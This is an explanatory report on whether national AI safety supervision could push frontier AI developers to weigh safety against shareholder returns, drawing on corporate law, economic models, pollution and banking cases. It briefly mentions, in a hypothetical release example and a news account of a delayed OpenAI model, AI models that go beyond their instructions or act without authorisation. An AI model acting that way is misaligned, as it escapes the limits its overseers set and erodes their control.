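# Whether national AI safety supervision can make companies weigh safety against shareholder priorities

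## What does it mean for a company to weigh safety against shareholder interests?

National AI safety supervision is a public body's continuing oversight of frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The body's officials can demand information that a company keeps private, and they use their own judgement about how to act on it. Investors in these companies gain from speed, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares in its maker. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision would change the decision to release a risky model by bringing the public interest into a choice that the company otherwise makes alone.

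Governments and courts have other ways to influence companies. Rule-making sets general requirements in advance for every company of a given kind. In an audit, an outside organisation checks one company's controls at a particular time. Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm it has caused. Supervision, which developed in banking, gives supervisors access to a company's internal documents, meetings and staff, and lets them respond in ways that range from informal advice to delaying a product or revoking a licence.

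### One release decision

Suppose a frontier developer has a model ready to release. In testing, the model has sometimes gone beyond its instructions, and the safety team wants another month to find the cause. A rival is about to release a model of similar ability.

The chief executive and a few senior managers would normally make this decision. The board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive, may approve it, overrule it or never hear of it. Shareholders don't vote on product launches, but they can influence the company by electing directors, selling their shares and occasionally suing.

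Managers lose customers if they wait a month, and many of them own shares whose value depends on growth. A release that goes badly could cost them their jobs. Directors may face angry investors if the rival pulls ahead, and public blame if a rushed model does serious damage. Shareholders lose some revenue and some of the company's lead by waiting, but a scandal would cost them money too, so part of the extra testing pays for itself. *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds employees and suppliers to those who gain from speed. AI companies pay scarce researchers partly in equity, and large technology companies that supply resources also hold stakes, so both groups have reason to press for profit even where a company has reduced its ordinary shareholders' power. Members of the public would bear much of the harm from a serious failure but have no say in the decision.

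OpenAI and Anthropic both faced versions of this choice in autumn 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company needed to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). In an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart".

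*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some researchers and employees doubt such restraint will last and fear that executives will choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

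### Care, loyalty and business judgement

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs much of what US directors may do. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the state, describes two duties that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders (shareholders). The duty of care requires directors to learn the material facts before they decide and to question what managers tell them. Courts find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent, meaning they departed drastically from what a careful director would do. Even then, a company's charter may excuse them from paying damages. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and to keep their personal interests out of the decision.

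Judges apply these duties with a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and the board acts with due care and in good faith, a court will not reconsider the merits of its decision, even if it turns out badly. Will (2026), a Delaware judge who applies the rule, defended it in *Back to Basics*, arguing that judges are not business people and that directors would stop taking risks if they faced a lawsuit over every failed decision.

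Company law leaves the choice between waiting and releasing largely to the directors. In the example, a board that reads the safety team's report and asks what the rival's release would cost faces little risk in court, whether it then votes to wait another month or to release at once.

### The dispute over shareholder primacy

People disagree more about what directors should aim for. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Will holds that the interests of employees, customers or the community "can be a means, but not an end". She argues that a board would answer to nobody if it could defend any decision by naming some group that benefits. Miller (2023), in *The Journal of Corporation Law*, similarly argues that courts defer heavily to directors about the means they choose and how long they wait for a return, but that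 the end must be value for shareholders.

This restricts the board in the example less than it might seem. A month of testing can protect the company's reputation, keep its business customers and prevent lawsuits, and directors can honestly record those reasons. They would run into trouble if they announced that they had chosen the delay for humanity's sake even though it would leave shareholders permanently poorer. The more shareholders give up, the harder it also becomes to justify a delay as being in their interest. A board that permanently shelved its best model might struggle to name any return to the people who had paid for it.

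Critics of shareholder primacy reject the aim of maximising shareholder value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews the work of two of them, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were answering Milton Friedman's argument that companies should pursue only profit. They reply that regulation cannot make companies bear every cost they impose on others, and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to clean up. Shareholders also care about things besides money, so they argue that a company should serve its shareholders' welfare as a whole. They add that boards believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, and that this belief can push them towards profit even when nobody is threatening to sue or to buy the company.

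An attempt to widen the duty through the courts failed in 2024. A Meta shareholder argued that most investors hold shares across the whole market, so directors should avoid profits that damage the wider economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) ruled that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. By the same reasoning, a pension fund that owns shares in a frontier developer and many other businesses cannot insist that the developer protect those other businesses. The judge added that a company's founders may write a different duty into its charter.

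Directors have discretion only within the law. The State of Delaware explains that a director may not cause a company to break the law to make a profit, and Will describes environmental, labour and consumer laws as the boundaries within which directors create value. A supervisor's binding order to postpone a release would be another such boundary. The directors could challenge the order in court, but they could not weigh obeying it against other considerations.

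### Public benefit corporations

A company can also change its directors' duties by choosing a different legal form. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and also has a trust with power to elect directors. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations that are publicly traded or plan to be.

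Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but its Court of Chancery did not rule on the directors' duties until 29 July 2026. In that case, a committee of independent directors at a private company that needed money negotiated a financing that would raise two investors' holding from about 25 percent of the company to nearly 85 percent, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court applied the balancing duty instead and dismissed the claims. It relied on a statutory safe harbour, which protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary,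 sound judgment would approve". Because the dispute was about money, the ruling does not show how a court would treat a complaint that directors had neglected the public benefit.

Under the Delaware Code, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing share price of $106.45 on 30 November, about 18,800 shares would be enough, which an investment fund could easily hold. A person injured by an unsafe model could not sue under the balancing duty, because the public benefit named in the company's charter does not give directors a duty to the public. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that benefit, but the statute does not require it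 to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

Under this form, the board in the example would not need a profit-based reason for delay. The directors could openly say that they had put public safety ahead of some of their shareholders' returns. They could also favour those returns over safety and claim the same safe harbour. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records scholars' doubts about both points: stockholders have weak means of making directors balance these interests, and the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary companies who choose to consider other people.

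### The British duty to "have regard"

British law makes shareholders' benefit the aim but requires directors to consider other matters in pursuing it. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to a list of matters that includes long-term consequences, employees, and the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment. To the extent that a company has adopted purposes other than its members' benefit, directors must pursue those purposes.

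The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on Individual Duties* (2006), call this principle "enlightened shareholder value" and warn that lip service to the list is not enough. But directors still decide what counts as success. A director who acts in good faith is also not liable for a failure of process if following the proper process would have led him to the same decision. In the example, a British board would have to consider the model's effect on the public but could then release it.

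### Permission, consideration and changed decisions

"Making companies weigh safety" can therefore mean three different things, each with its own kind of evidence:

- **Permission:** directors may favour safety at some cost to shareholders. The evidence is legal: a statute, a charter, or a court's refusal to punish directors who delayed a product.
- **Consideration:** directors must take safety into account before they decide, though they may then decide either way. The evidence includes risk assessments that reached the board, minutes of a real discussion, and penalties for boards that skipped it.
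- **Changed decisions:** the company acts differently from how it would otherwise have acted. The evidence is releases delayed, money and staff assigned to safety work, and known faults fixed before launch.

The allegations against Meta illustrate how a company can consider a harm without changing its decisions. Laster summarised the complaint and assumed its facts were true for the purpose of his ruling. According to the complaint, internal reports found that greater use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, and Meta allegedly chose not to act because young users were vital to its revenue. The complaint also compared $5 billion of safety spending with $44 billion of share buybacks in 2021. The comparison gives some idea of Meta's priorities, but a spending total cannot establish which faults the money fixed.

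Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a changed decision because the company also reassigned staff. It shifted dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to security, monitoring and alignment (making models behave as people intend). It was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the episode is a weak test of how the company weighs safety against shareholder interests. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, so the directors did not have to stick to their decision while the share price fell.

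Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own choice, which makes it a poor guide to what a supervisor could achieve. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and Beaumont described new pressure on the industry at that time to answer for misuse of its models. Political pressure may have influenced the timing, or the researchers' concerns may have been enough on their own.

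An observer would need to know what a company would have done without a supervisor before crediting the supervisor with delaying a release. Company announcements seldom show this, because they publicise releases that managers postponed but rarely those that went ahead over a safety team's objections. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but asked for a way to determine how the company had reached it and for oversight independent of the company.

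## Why might a profit-seeking developer spend too little on safety?

Even a company that cares only about profit will keep spending on safety testing until another dollar saves it less than a dollar in expected losses. That may be too little for everyone else, because outsiders bear much of the harm from an unsafe model, the company cannot lose more than it is worth, competition makes it expensive to delay a release, and buyers struggle to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

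### Harm to outsiders and the limit on losses

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it an externality. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they bought nothing from the developer. They could sue, but they would have to show that the model made the attack possible and that the developer was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

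Even if a court held the developer responsible for all the harm it caused, the company could pay only from its own assets. Its shareholders would lose at most the value of their shares, because the law protects their other property. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for someone who cannot pay the damages they owe. He cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A developer worth $500 billion could cover damage on the scale of Katrina, but only about 3 percent of a cost as large as the pandemic's.

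If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose nothing more when it is larger still. They therefore gain from making such a disaster less likely, but not from making it smaller, unless the company would then survive.

### Competition and hidden safety

A developer without rivals would lose little by delaying, since most of its customers would still be there a month later, but a developer with rivals may lose some customers for good. Friedman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a slower pace but none can trust the others to keep to it. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that the technology was coming with or without him.

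Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built an economic model that separates the race for a commercial prize from the externality, which is the loss a catastrophe at one developer would impose on the others. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable during a "takeoff" period. This period begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer would destroy the future profits of all three, but each counts only its own share of that loss. Finishing the takeoff earlier also gives a developer a better chance of winning the prize.

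The racing developers in this model finish in 18 months, whereas under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff they would take 69 months. Gan then removes the contest but leaves the externality in place. This closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if that chance is 25 percent. These shares depend on which of the two forces is removed first, because each magnifies the other. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap in the first case and 44 percent in the second. A single developer that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

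Gan's inputs are illustrative, and his result depends heavily on one of them, the strength of the contest. He sets it at whatever level makes the developers devote half their computing power to capability research. Impatience and the externality cannot explain such a fast race on their own, so the contest has to account for the rest. The model shows how competition could dominate, but it does not measure how strongly competition affects real companies. It also leaves out losses to the public, so even the common rule protects only the developers' own stakes.

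In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and people also responded to what their opponent had just done. Falling behind can also slow a real company's growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. Revenue still rose by more than 40 percent that quarter, so a temporary lag need not be ruinous.

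Buyers may not reward a developer for delaying a model's release to do more safety testing, because they cannot easily judge how safe the model is. They can compare the speed, price and abilities of two models in an afternoon, but a dangerous fault that appears once in a million uses will probably not appear in a trial. Advertising may not help, because a developer that spent an extra month on marketing can claim to have spent it on testing. If customers cannot tell the two models apart, they will not pay more for the tested one, and the careful developer bears the cost of testing alone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models before sale, gives this information gap between companies and everyone else as one of the main reasons for official approval.

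### The release decision as a formula

One inequality brings these pressures together for the company that must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for longer. A company interested only in profit ships now if

profit from releasing *d* days earlier > Δ*p* · min(*H*, *W*) + *q* · *F*

On the right, Δ*p* is the added chance of disaster from skipping the tests, *H* is the harm a disaster would do, and *W* is the most the company can lose. The term min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of *H* and *W*. The last term is the expected penalty, where *q* is the chance that an authority catches the company shipping too early and *F* is the cost of the sanction. Competition raises the left side by making each day of delay more expensive. The inequality has no term for customers who would pay extra for the tested model because its safety is hidden from them.

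The formula assumes that a disaster would cost the company the full harm up to *W*. If victims could not prove who was responsible, the company would lose less and have even more reason to ship.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion earns $20 million in profit a day and could release 30 days earlier by skipping the tests. Skipping them would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cause $5 trillion of harm.

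The company gains 30 × $20 million, or $0.6 billion, by shipping now. Its expected loss is 0.1 percent of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it ships. The expected loss to society is 0.1 percent of $5 trillion, or $5 billion. The early release would be worth that risk only if customers valued the extra month of access at at least $4.4 billion more than they paid for it.

| Sanction for shipping early | Gain from shipping | Company's expected loss | Choice |
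|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | Ship |
| $1 million fine, certain to follow | $0.6 billion | $0.501 billion | Ship |
| 50 percent chance of a 60-day hold | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | Wait |

A fine of $1 million, roughly the scale that recent state AI laws use, would not change the company's decision. Even if the company were certain to pay it, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to do that. A 60-day hold on the product would cost $1.2 billion in lost profit, so a 50 percent chance of one would add $0.6 billion to the expected loss and reverse the decision. With these numbers, any chance above about 8 percent would be enough.

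A hold also remains a deterrent as the company grows, whereas a fixed fine becomes trivial as profits rise. A 50 percent chance of losing 60 days is an expected loss of 30 days, which cancels the 30 days gained by shipping early, whether a day is worth $2 million or $200 million. But the sanction must depend on what the company does. If officials held back carefully tested models as often as rushed ones, the threat would add the same expected delay to both options and give the company no reason to wait.

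The added chance of disaster, Δ*p*, is the hardest number to estimate, and a small difference in it can change the company's decision. Without any sanction, this company would wait only if it put Δ*p* above 0.12 percent. If lost profit is the only cost of waiting, society would gain from waiting whenever Δ*p* is above 0.012 percent. Between those two figures, the company ships, and the expected loss to other people is larger than its gain. No test can reliably distinguish a 0.10 percent risk from a 0.15 percent one, so managers who want to ship can believe the lower estimate.

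The daily profit is realistic for a leading developer. Mowshowitz gives early figures, reported by Bloomberg, of $16.8 billion in revenue for Anthropic's third quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That comes to about $1.85 billion over 92 days, or $20 million a day. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus later put the margin at 15 percent. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts the adjusted profit at $2.463 billion, or nearly $27 million a day. At that rate, waiting the 30 days would cost the company about $0.8 billion, so it would accept a somewhat higher risk before choosing to wait.

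These adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan reports that under standard accounting, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, mainly because it had bought expensive computing power at short notice. Company-wide profit is also only a rough guide to the value of one release. Older models keep bringing in revenue during a delay, so waiting costs less than the example suggests, but a customer who leaves during that month may stay away for years, which would raise the cost.

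### Customers who pay for safer models

The main counterargument is that many buyers care about safety because accidents cost them money. Businesses often build a developer's model into their own products. A travel agency, for example, will lose customers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so it has a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce an economic model of how much safety such a market would produce.

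Decisions in Tsoy's model follow a fixed order. One provider first chooses how much safety training to give its AI model. Several competing firms then bargain with it over the fee for access. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally how much of its product to sell. The cost to a firm of producing one unit is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

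Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model is *a*, while *b* reflects how much imperfect training costs the firm, and β is how quickly more data reduces that cost. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

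In the basic model, the provider faces no legal liability or reputational damage from accidents. But it still invests in safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for an AI model that causes them fewer losses. Its return also grows with the number of firms it supplies, because the same training helps them all. But bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the firms, so the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

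Competition, by contrast, pushes firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a firm that lowers its accident costs can take sales from its rivals. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a given cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to all five together. But competition also shrinks the profits that fund this spending, so fiercer competition can still reduce the total spent on safety.

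In this model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total investment, and raises it when the market alone would have fallen short. If the firms rely on the provider to do more, they cut back on their own training, but by no more than the provider adds. A very strict standard could make the product unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market. These findings assume that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

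Tsoy's results give good reason to expect markets to reduce insulting replies, bad advice and other everyday failures, but they are little guide to disasters, which he expressly leaves out. The buyers in his model suffer the accidents themselves, and they know how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate the fee. Neither is true of a rare fault that injures strangers. In the release example, customers would change the company's decision if they paid at least $0.1 billion more for a model with another month of testing. They might pay that to avoid faults in their own products, but they have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

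### Evidence from pollution and workplace injuries

Managers at DuPont, the American chemical company, faced a similar choice in 1984. They had just learned that PFOA, a toxic chemical the company used to make the non-stick coating Teflon, was in the drinking water of communities near a West Virginia plant. They could stop using it, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

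Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents uncovered by lawsuits to estimate the costs and benefits of the pollution. In 1984 values, using the chemical was worth about $1.1 billion in profit, and burning the waste would have cost $18.8 million. They estimated the harm at $369 million, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people living nearby and excluding environmental damage. Controlling the pollution was clearly better for society.

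For shareholders, however, spending $18.8 million to avoid penalties made financial sense only if the chance of getting caught was above roughly 19 percent. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in settlements and related costs, but most of that came in 2017, 33 years after the decision. Discounted to 1984, the penalties were worth about $100 million. Any expected damage to DuPont's reputation would lower the 19 percent threshold, but by the time the story came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

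The 19 percent is a break-even point. Shapira and Zingales say they cannot know what odds the managers had in mind, but they have reasons to think the managers saw lower odds. In 1991 the US environmental regulator offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for late reports about risks and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. The lawsuits against DuPont also succeeded through luck. For example, one lawyer knew the industry from defending it, and staff had written candid emails without realising that the company's servers stored them.

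DuPont was never close to bankruptcy over PFOA, so the cap on its losses does not explain the decision. Instead, time and secrecy reduced the liability it could expect, as *W* does in the release example. Harm from an AI model might come to light faster, which would give the company more reason to fear liability. But when the company holds the evidence, a larger penalty can also give managers more reason to hide it, so Shapira and Zingales prefer measures that bring information out. They chose DuPont because it was a respected company with the money to behave well. One case cannot establish how often companies make such calculations, but it shows that a good reputation and a large legal department do not always prevent them.

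Pressure from the stock market can affect safety even if no one deliberately weighs safety against profit. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared workplace injuries at US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that barely reach a forecast are more likely to have made an extra effort to reach it. OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication, reports that the data covered 2002 to 2011 and that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, against one in 27 at the others.

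Summarising their research in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent. They attribute it to companies cutting spending that they could postpone, which may include training and supervision, and to employees producing more, probably by working faster or longer. The difference was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk.

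The study found only a correlation, and companies that narrowly meet forecasts may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries. Even so, the correlation is weaker where injuries cost companies more, which fits the idea that managers attend to safety when neglecting it is expensive. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where unions or internal controls are weak. Analysts may therefore improve safety by watching a company, but harm it by setting forecasts that managers try to meet. Workers can at least claim compensation and bargain with their employer, while strangers harmed by an AI model usually can't do either.

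### Shareholders who own the whole market

Shareholders can gain when a company takes risks at others' expense, but many also own shares in other companies that could be harmed. Pension funds and index funds hold small stakes in thousands of companies, and a large enough disaster at one would damage the rest. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) argues that such investors can lose when a bank's managers maximise its share price.

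Their example is a bank worth $1 million. A manager owns half of it, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can adopt a risky strategy with a 90 percent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of destroying the bank. On average the strategy earns about $200,000, so each side expects to gain $100,000 on its bank shares. But the bank's failure would also cut the value of all other companies by 10 percent, costing the diversified investors $10 million. Since the chance of failure is 10 percent, their expected loss on those shares is $1 million. Overall, they expect to lose $900,000 from a strategy that the manager expects to profit from.

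The stock market would not stop the manager from taking the risk. An investor who sold the bank's shares would give up the $100,000 of expected gain and still suffer if the bank failed. Buying the shares remains worthwhile, so their price rises as the bank takes more risk. Armour and Gordon conclude that paying managers to raise the share price makes the problem worse in a bank whose failure could spread.

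The same arithmetic applies to the illustrative AI release. Shipping early earns the developer's owners $0.6 billion against an expected loss of $0.5 billion, a net gain of $0.1 billion. A fund that owns 1 percent of every company would receive $1 million of that. If the disaster would wipe $2 trillion off the value of other companies, the fund's expected loss on them is $20 million. The fund would be better off if the developer waited, as it would whenever the damage to other companies exceeded $100 billion. The calculation leaves out what those companies might gain from using a better model a month sooner.

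Some writers hope that such investors will themselves restrain companies. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects funds that own the whole market to resist companies that push costs onto the rest of it, though he notes that hedge funds and other undiversified investors take a different view. Founders and employees, who often hold much of their wealth in one AI company, are more like the manager in the bank example. Diversified funds also cannot rely on the courts, as the failed suit against Meta's directors showed.

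Armour and Gordon are more cautious about companies outside finance. A nuclear accident or an oil spill causes direct physical harm, which courts can make the company pay for, and governments tend to punish the company, whereas they would rescue a bank. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, US officials hinted that BP could lose its drilling licences, and the company had recorded $42.7 billion in costs by the end of 2013. The same rules would apply to an AI disaster that injured people directly, though compensation would be limited to what the developer could pay. Purely financial losses are much harder to recover in court, and faulty software is the only product outside finance that Armour and Gordon name as a possible cause of them.

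## How does supervision work, and how would it reach a company's decisions?

In the release example, about an 8 percent chance of a 60-day hold was enough to make a profit-seeking developer finish its tests. That threat works only if officials can find out that a company has skipped its tests and have the power to act. Wills defines supervision as the combination of the two.

### Information and discretion

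According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York law already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which evaluate their models' abilities and risks. But the company writes these documents and largely chooses the evidence in them. A supervisor could ask for the test results the company left out, interview the people who ran the tests, and sit in on the meeting where the company sets the launch date.

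Wills would create this access by law. The legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results, and ask for more when something worried them. They would also learn about new abilities the company had not announced and its own use of AI tools. Such a law applies to the company as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also recommends this approach in place of laws about particular models or uses.

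Officials could advise a company, require changes to a model, delay a release, revoke a licence, or spread a safer practice from one developer to the others. Wills expects companies to cooperate partly because those that volunteer information can hope for lighter oversight.

Under fixed rules, an agency writes a requirement in advance and punishes companies that break it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Companies and officials may also disagree about what a rule covers. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, so the duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports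 that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, possibly in part because the scope of the duty is unclear. A supervisor could have asked OpenAI about the incident even if it didn't meet the definition.

Outside evaluators can have much of a supervisor's access without its powers, such as the power to stop a release. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October 2026 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators who work inside the company can follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models, and can speak directly to employees.

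Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation, contrasted this with banking, where examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, at the extreme, close it. Her comments to CNBC appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can force a developer to make an informed decision. The developer may still decide to release the model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls an evaluator who can only look and publish an auditor, and reserves "supervisor" for someone who can also stop specified actions.

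### Continuous oversight by a dedicated team

Many regulators look closely at a company only when it applies for an approval or an inspection falls due. But supervisors of the largest banks and nuclear power plants receive information about them all year round, and some staff work on a single company long enough to learn how it operates.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes this work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank. In 2014 each of the largest firms it oversaw had a dedicated team of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. About nine specialists in particular risks also worked with each team, so about 21 people followed each firm. They met the firm's managers regularly, received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and could request any data the firm produced. As remote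 access improved, the teams cut the time they spent at the firm's offices from roughly 90 percent of their hours to 55 percent.

Continuous oversight is expensive, so few industries get it. It makes sense where an accident could cost society far more than the oversight does, and where there are few enough companies for each to have its own team. The New York Fed had 12 such firms in early 2016, and the United States has 54 nuclear power plants. Continuous oversight is most useful where companies could learn to game a standard report, where outsiders need a long time to understand an organisation, and where safety can deteriorate between inspections.

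Frontier AI fits this description well. Only a handful of US companies develop it, and a model can become dangerous during training or internal use, when there is no product launch to prompt an inspection. But AI developers lack the widely accepted measures of risk that banks and nuclear engineers have. Supporters of supervision see this as a reason to prefer judgement to fixed rules, though it also gives the supervisor less to base a judgement on.

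Supervisors usually start with how a company manages risk: who looks for dangers, who can object to a decision, and what reaches the board. Twenty-one people cannot recheck the work of thousands of employees, and Eisenbach and colleagues report that the volume of documents alone is a challenge. The Federal Reserve also wants banks to remain responsible for finding and controlling risks. In addition, supervisors may be able to spot a poor process before it leads to harm.

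The teams examine an underlying risk themselves when they spot a possible problem or don't understand part of the business. In 2014 the equivalent of 189 staff supervised the New York Fed's largest firms. About 46 of them worked on these deeper checks and 30 on programmes that compared firms with one another. The remaining 113 did routine monitoring and other tasks.

An AI supervisor working this way would first ask whether a developer had a rule for when a model was safe enough to release, and whether anyone had the authority to block a release. It would repeat the developer's tests only for selected models. A careful process can still approve a dangerous model, especially when the tests are unreliable.

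### One release under supervision

Suppose the developer in the release example, whose model sometimes goes beyond its instructions, has a supervisor with these powers. Without the threat of a sanction, the company would release the model 30 days early, because that would bring in $0.6 billion against an expected loss of $0.5 billion. The steps below are hypothetical but follow the Federal Reserve's practice.

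The supervisory team first learns of the problem from a monthly report that lists incidents in testing and the planned release date. Filing the report barely changes the company's calculation. It would make it harder for the company to claim later that nobody knew, which slightly raises what the company might have to pay after a disaster. The team can see the release date, but it needs the papers that managers write for one another to find out why they chose it. Bank supervisors look especially closely at these papers because they show what the decision-makers knew.

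A member of the team then asks the head of product, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", an example question from Eisenbach and colleagues. She asks the head of safety the same question separately, since conflicting answers can point to a problem. Managers who favour the lowest plausible estimate of the risk now have to defend it to someone who gains nothing from the launch. The head of safety mentions asking for another month of testing, which the chief executive refused. The supervisor learns of this objection only because the head of safety was willing to talk.

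A written record would depend less on that person's courage. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record, before each important decision, who challenged it, what they said, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

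Next, the team requests the full internal test results and repeats some of the tests. If the results persuaded managers that skipping the remaining tests added 0.15 percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of 0.1, the company's expected loss would rise to $0.75 billion and the company would wait without being threatened. No test is that precise, so the team is more likely to find something cruder, such as a failure that the company left out of its summary. The team can't learn about commercial pressure from test results, so it also asks for the product group's bonus plan. Bank teams include specialists who cover incentive pay. This company's plan rewards a launch before the end of the quarter.

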